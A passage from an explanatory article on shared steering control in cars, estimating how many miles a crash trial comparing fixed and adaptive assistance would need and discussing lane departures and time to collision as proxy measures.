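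*Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) reproduces the trade-off with a simulated driver. The guidance stops at the first curve, 70 seconds into the drive, and the simulated driver carries on for one second as though it were still there. The more the simulated driver relies on the guidance, the better it keeps its lane before the guidance stops and the more sharply its lane keeping worsens afterwards. The one-second delay is an assumption, and a driver looking at a screen could take much longer. *Automated Driving Systems* (2022) notes that few studies of shared control cover drivers who are busy with another task and must then take over.

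A test of an adaptive scheme should stop the assistance while β is high. A driver looking down at β = 1.9 loses nearly twice as much help as one at β = 1, just when they are least ready. Testing drivers again some minutes later would show whether any effect lasts. In another simulator, drivers who had returned to full control after a spell of highly automated driving followed the car ahead more closely and weaved more than a control group.

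### How many miles a crash trial would take

Crashes are rare, so a trial that counts them has to be enormous. With equal mileage in the two groups, a standard approximation for the miles each needs is

miles = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the crash rates under fixed and adaptive assistance. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If fixed assistance has two crashes per million miles and adaptive assistance cuts that by 20%, r₂ is 1.6 and each group needs 7.84 × 3.6 / 0.16, or about 176 million miles.

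Two per million is close to the current American figure. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles, or 1.88 per million miles. That rate counts a collision between two cars once but includes the miles driven by both. A trial follows individual cars, so it should use the rate at which cars are involved in crashes. The US National Safety Council reproduces NHTSA's estimate of 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, which gives 3.3 per million miles.

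| What the trial counts | Events per million miles, fixed group | Miles per group to detect a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, round figure | 2 | 176 million |
| Police-reported crashes, 2024 | 1.88 | 188 million |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes, 2024 | 3.32 | 106 million |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes, 2024 | 0.017 | 21 billion |

At 12,000 miles per car per year, each group would need about 8,900 cars to cover 106 million miles in a year. No university could run a trial that large, but a manufacturer could by randomly assigning one of two software settings to cars it has already sold.

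A 20% cut in all crashes is an optimistic target, because steering assistance can't prevent some of them, such as those caused by a driver running a red light. If it could affect a quarter of crashes and cut those by 20%, all crashes would fall by 5%, and a trial that counted every crash would need about 1.8 billion miles per group. Counting only the relevant crashes would reduce that to 425 million miles. The true numbers are higher, because drivers differ in how often they crash and don't use the assistance on every mile.

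### Measures that could stand in for crashes

Under the formula, detecting a 20% reduction in any type of event requires about 353 events in the fixed group, so the mileage needed depends on how often the event happens. If unintended lane departures happened once every 100 miles, 35,000 miles per group would be enough, or perhaps three times that if a few drivers produced most of them. On the Volvo test track, 15 drivers were enough to show a reduction.

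Lane departures are the best proxy for how well the assistance keeps the car in its lane while the driver isn't steering, provided experimenters separate them from deliberate ones, such as those made to pass a cyclist. For obstacles, time to collision (the time before two road users would meet if neither changed course or speed) is more useful. Experimenters should count how often it falls below a limit chosen in advance, say one second, because the average mostly reflects moments when nothing was wrong.

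Strong assistance can improve both measures in ordinary driving while making rare failures worse, as in the Delft bends. A trial therefore has to combine the results from ordinary driving and from failures. Suppose that fixed assistance allows 10 lane departures per 1,000 hours of ordinary driving and an adaptive scheme allows 8. Suppose also that when the automation fails while the driver is looking away, 40% of cars leave the lane under fixed assistance and 60% under the adaptive scheme. Each such failure then adds an expected 0.2 departures under the adaptive scheme compared with fixed assistance, so ten failures per 1,000 hours would cancel its advantage of 2 departures.

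These figures are invented, but a real trial could measure all of them except how often the automation fails while the driver is looking away. The departure rates would come from weeks of ordinary driving, and the two percentages from staged failures in a simulator. How often the automation fails this way depends on the car and its sensors, and only the manufacturer is likely to have the records.
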